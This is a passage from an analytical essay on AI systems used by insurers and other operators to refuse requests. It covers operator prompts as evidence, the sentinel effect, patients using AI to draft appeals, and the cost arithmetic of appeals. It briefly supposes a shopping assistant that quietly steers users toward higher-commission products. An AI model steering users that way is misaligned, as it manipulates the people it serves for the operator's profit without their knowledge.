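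Software can leave a much better record than a telephone call. An insurer can store the instructions it gave, the documents the model read and the recommendation it made. The instructions may be the most revealing part. A manager can let nurses know that they are approving too much without writing it down, but an operator has to express the same wish in a prompt, a setting or training data. A court can order the operator to produce all of these. An operator who knows this might give only a vague goal, such as reducing avoidable spending. Vague goals matter more as models get better at inferring what an operator wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants good judgment "in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address."

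Good records help only people who can get them, and the *Lokken* plaintiffs won't get nH Predict's code or data. Even complete logs would not show the sentinel effect, in which doctors request less care because they know their requests will be reviewed.

### Who would object, and to what

Patients in the 1990s had doctors on their side. Rejected tenants, job applicants and bank customers have no similar profession to intervene for them. The public benefit scandals show that lawyers, journalists and auditors can eventually provide some of this help, but it took them years.

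Refusals outside health care may cause less anger. People feared managed care because a refusal might come when they were seriously ill and couldn't leave their plan. Someone refused a $15 refund can shop elsewhere and may not need a new law. The comparison fits best where an operator controls something people badly need and can't easily get from someone else, such as housing or unemployment benefits.

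Insurance also differs from many uses of AI because refusing some requests keeps premiums down for all members. There is no comparable justification for a shopping assistant that steers users toward products with higher commissions. Yet its users may be less likely to complain because, like a patient whose doctor quietly dropped a request, they never receive a denial.

Some developers make promises about this kind of steering, at least for their own products. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimize responses for users' benefit rather than revenue. Such a promise covers the developer's own aims, but it does not determine what other businesses may tell the model to do.

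### Patients with AI of their own

Patients can also use a general-purpose AI model to explain a denial letter, compare their medical record with the insurer's criteria and draft an appeal, which is much of the work that now takes advocates hours. Kolt lists negotiating health insurance plans among the possible uses of AI agents.

So few people appeal that even a large increase in appeals would correct only a small share of denials. Appeals corrected about 0.1 percent of marketplace denials in 2024. If AI led ten times as many people to appeal and they won as often, that share would rise to about 1 percent. The success rate might well fall, though, because people with weaker cases would also find it easy to appeal, as they seem to in California's workers' compensation system.

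The success rate of people who use an appeal tool is poor evidence that it works. Patients already win about four in five appeals of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, so a tool whose users won 80 percent of them might have added nothing. A better test would offer the tool to a random half of the people who receive denials and compare how many in each half get the care they were denied. That would count people who appealed only because the tool made it easy, and people who were offered it but still didn't appeal. It would also show any harm done when the model weakened a good case by misstating the medical evidence.

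AI can't help a patient appeal a request that her doctor never made, and it is little use against a clear exclusion in her contract. More appeals could also overwhelm the people who decide them, since ten times as many external reviews would need far more doctors. SB 363, if the state adopted it, would fine plans for losing more than half their reviews. A plan that faced many weak appeals could then fall below that limit without approving any more care, because it would win more of the new cases.

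Easier appeals would still change the insurer's calculation. Suppose screening costs it $10 per refusal, 10 percent of refused patients appeal, and each appeal costs $200 to handle. Appeals then add an average of $20 per refusal, so a refusal has to save at least $30 to break even, before counting the appeals the insurer loses. If the insurer uses AI to answer appeals for a dollar each, the added cost drops to 10 cents. It can't cut the cost of external review this way, because it has to pay an independent organization for each case. Appeal tools would therefore put the most pressure on insurers by helping more patients reach external review.
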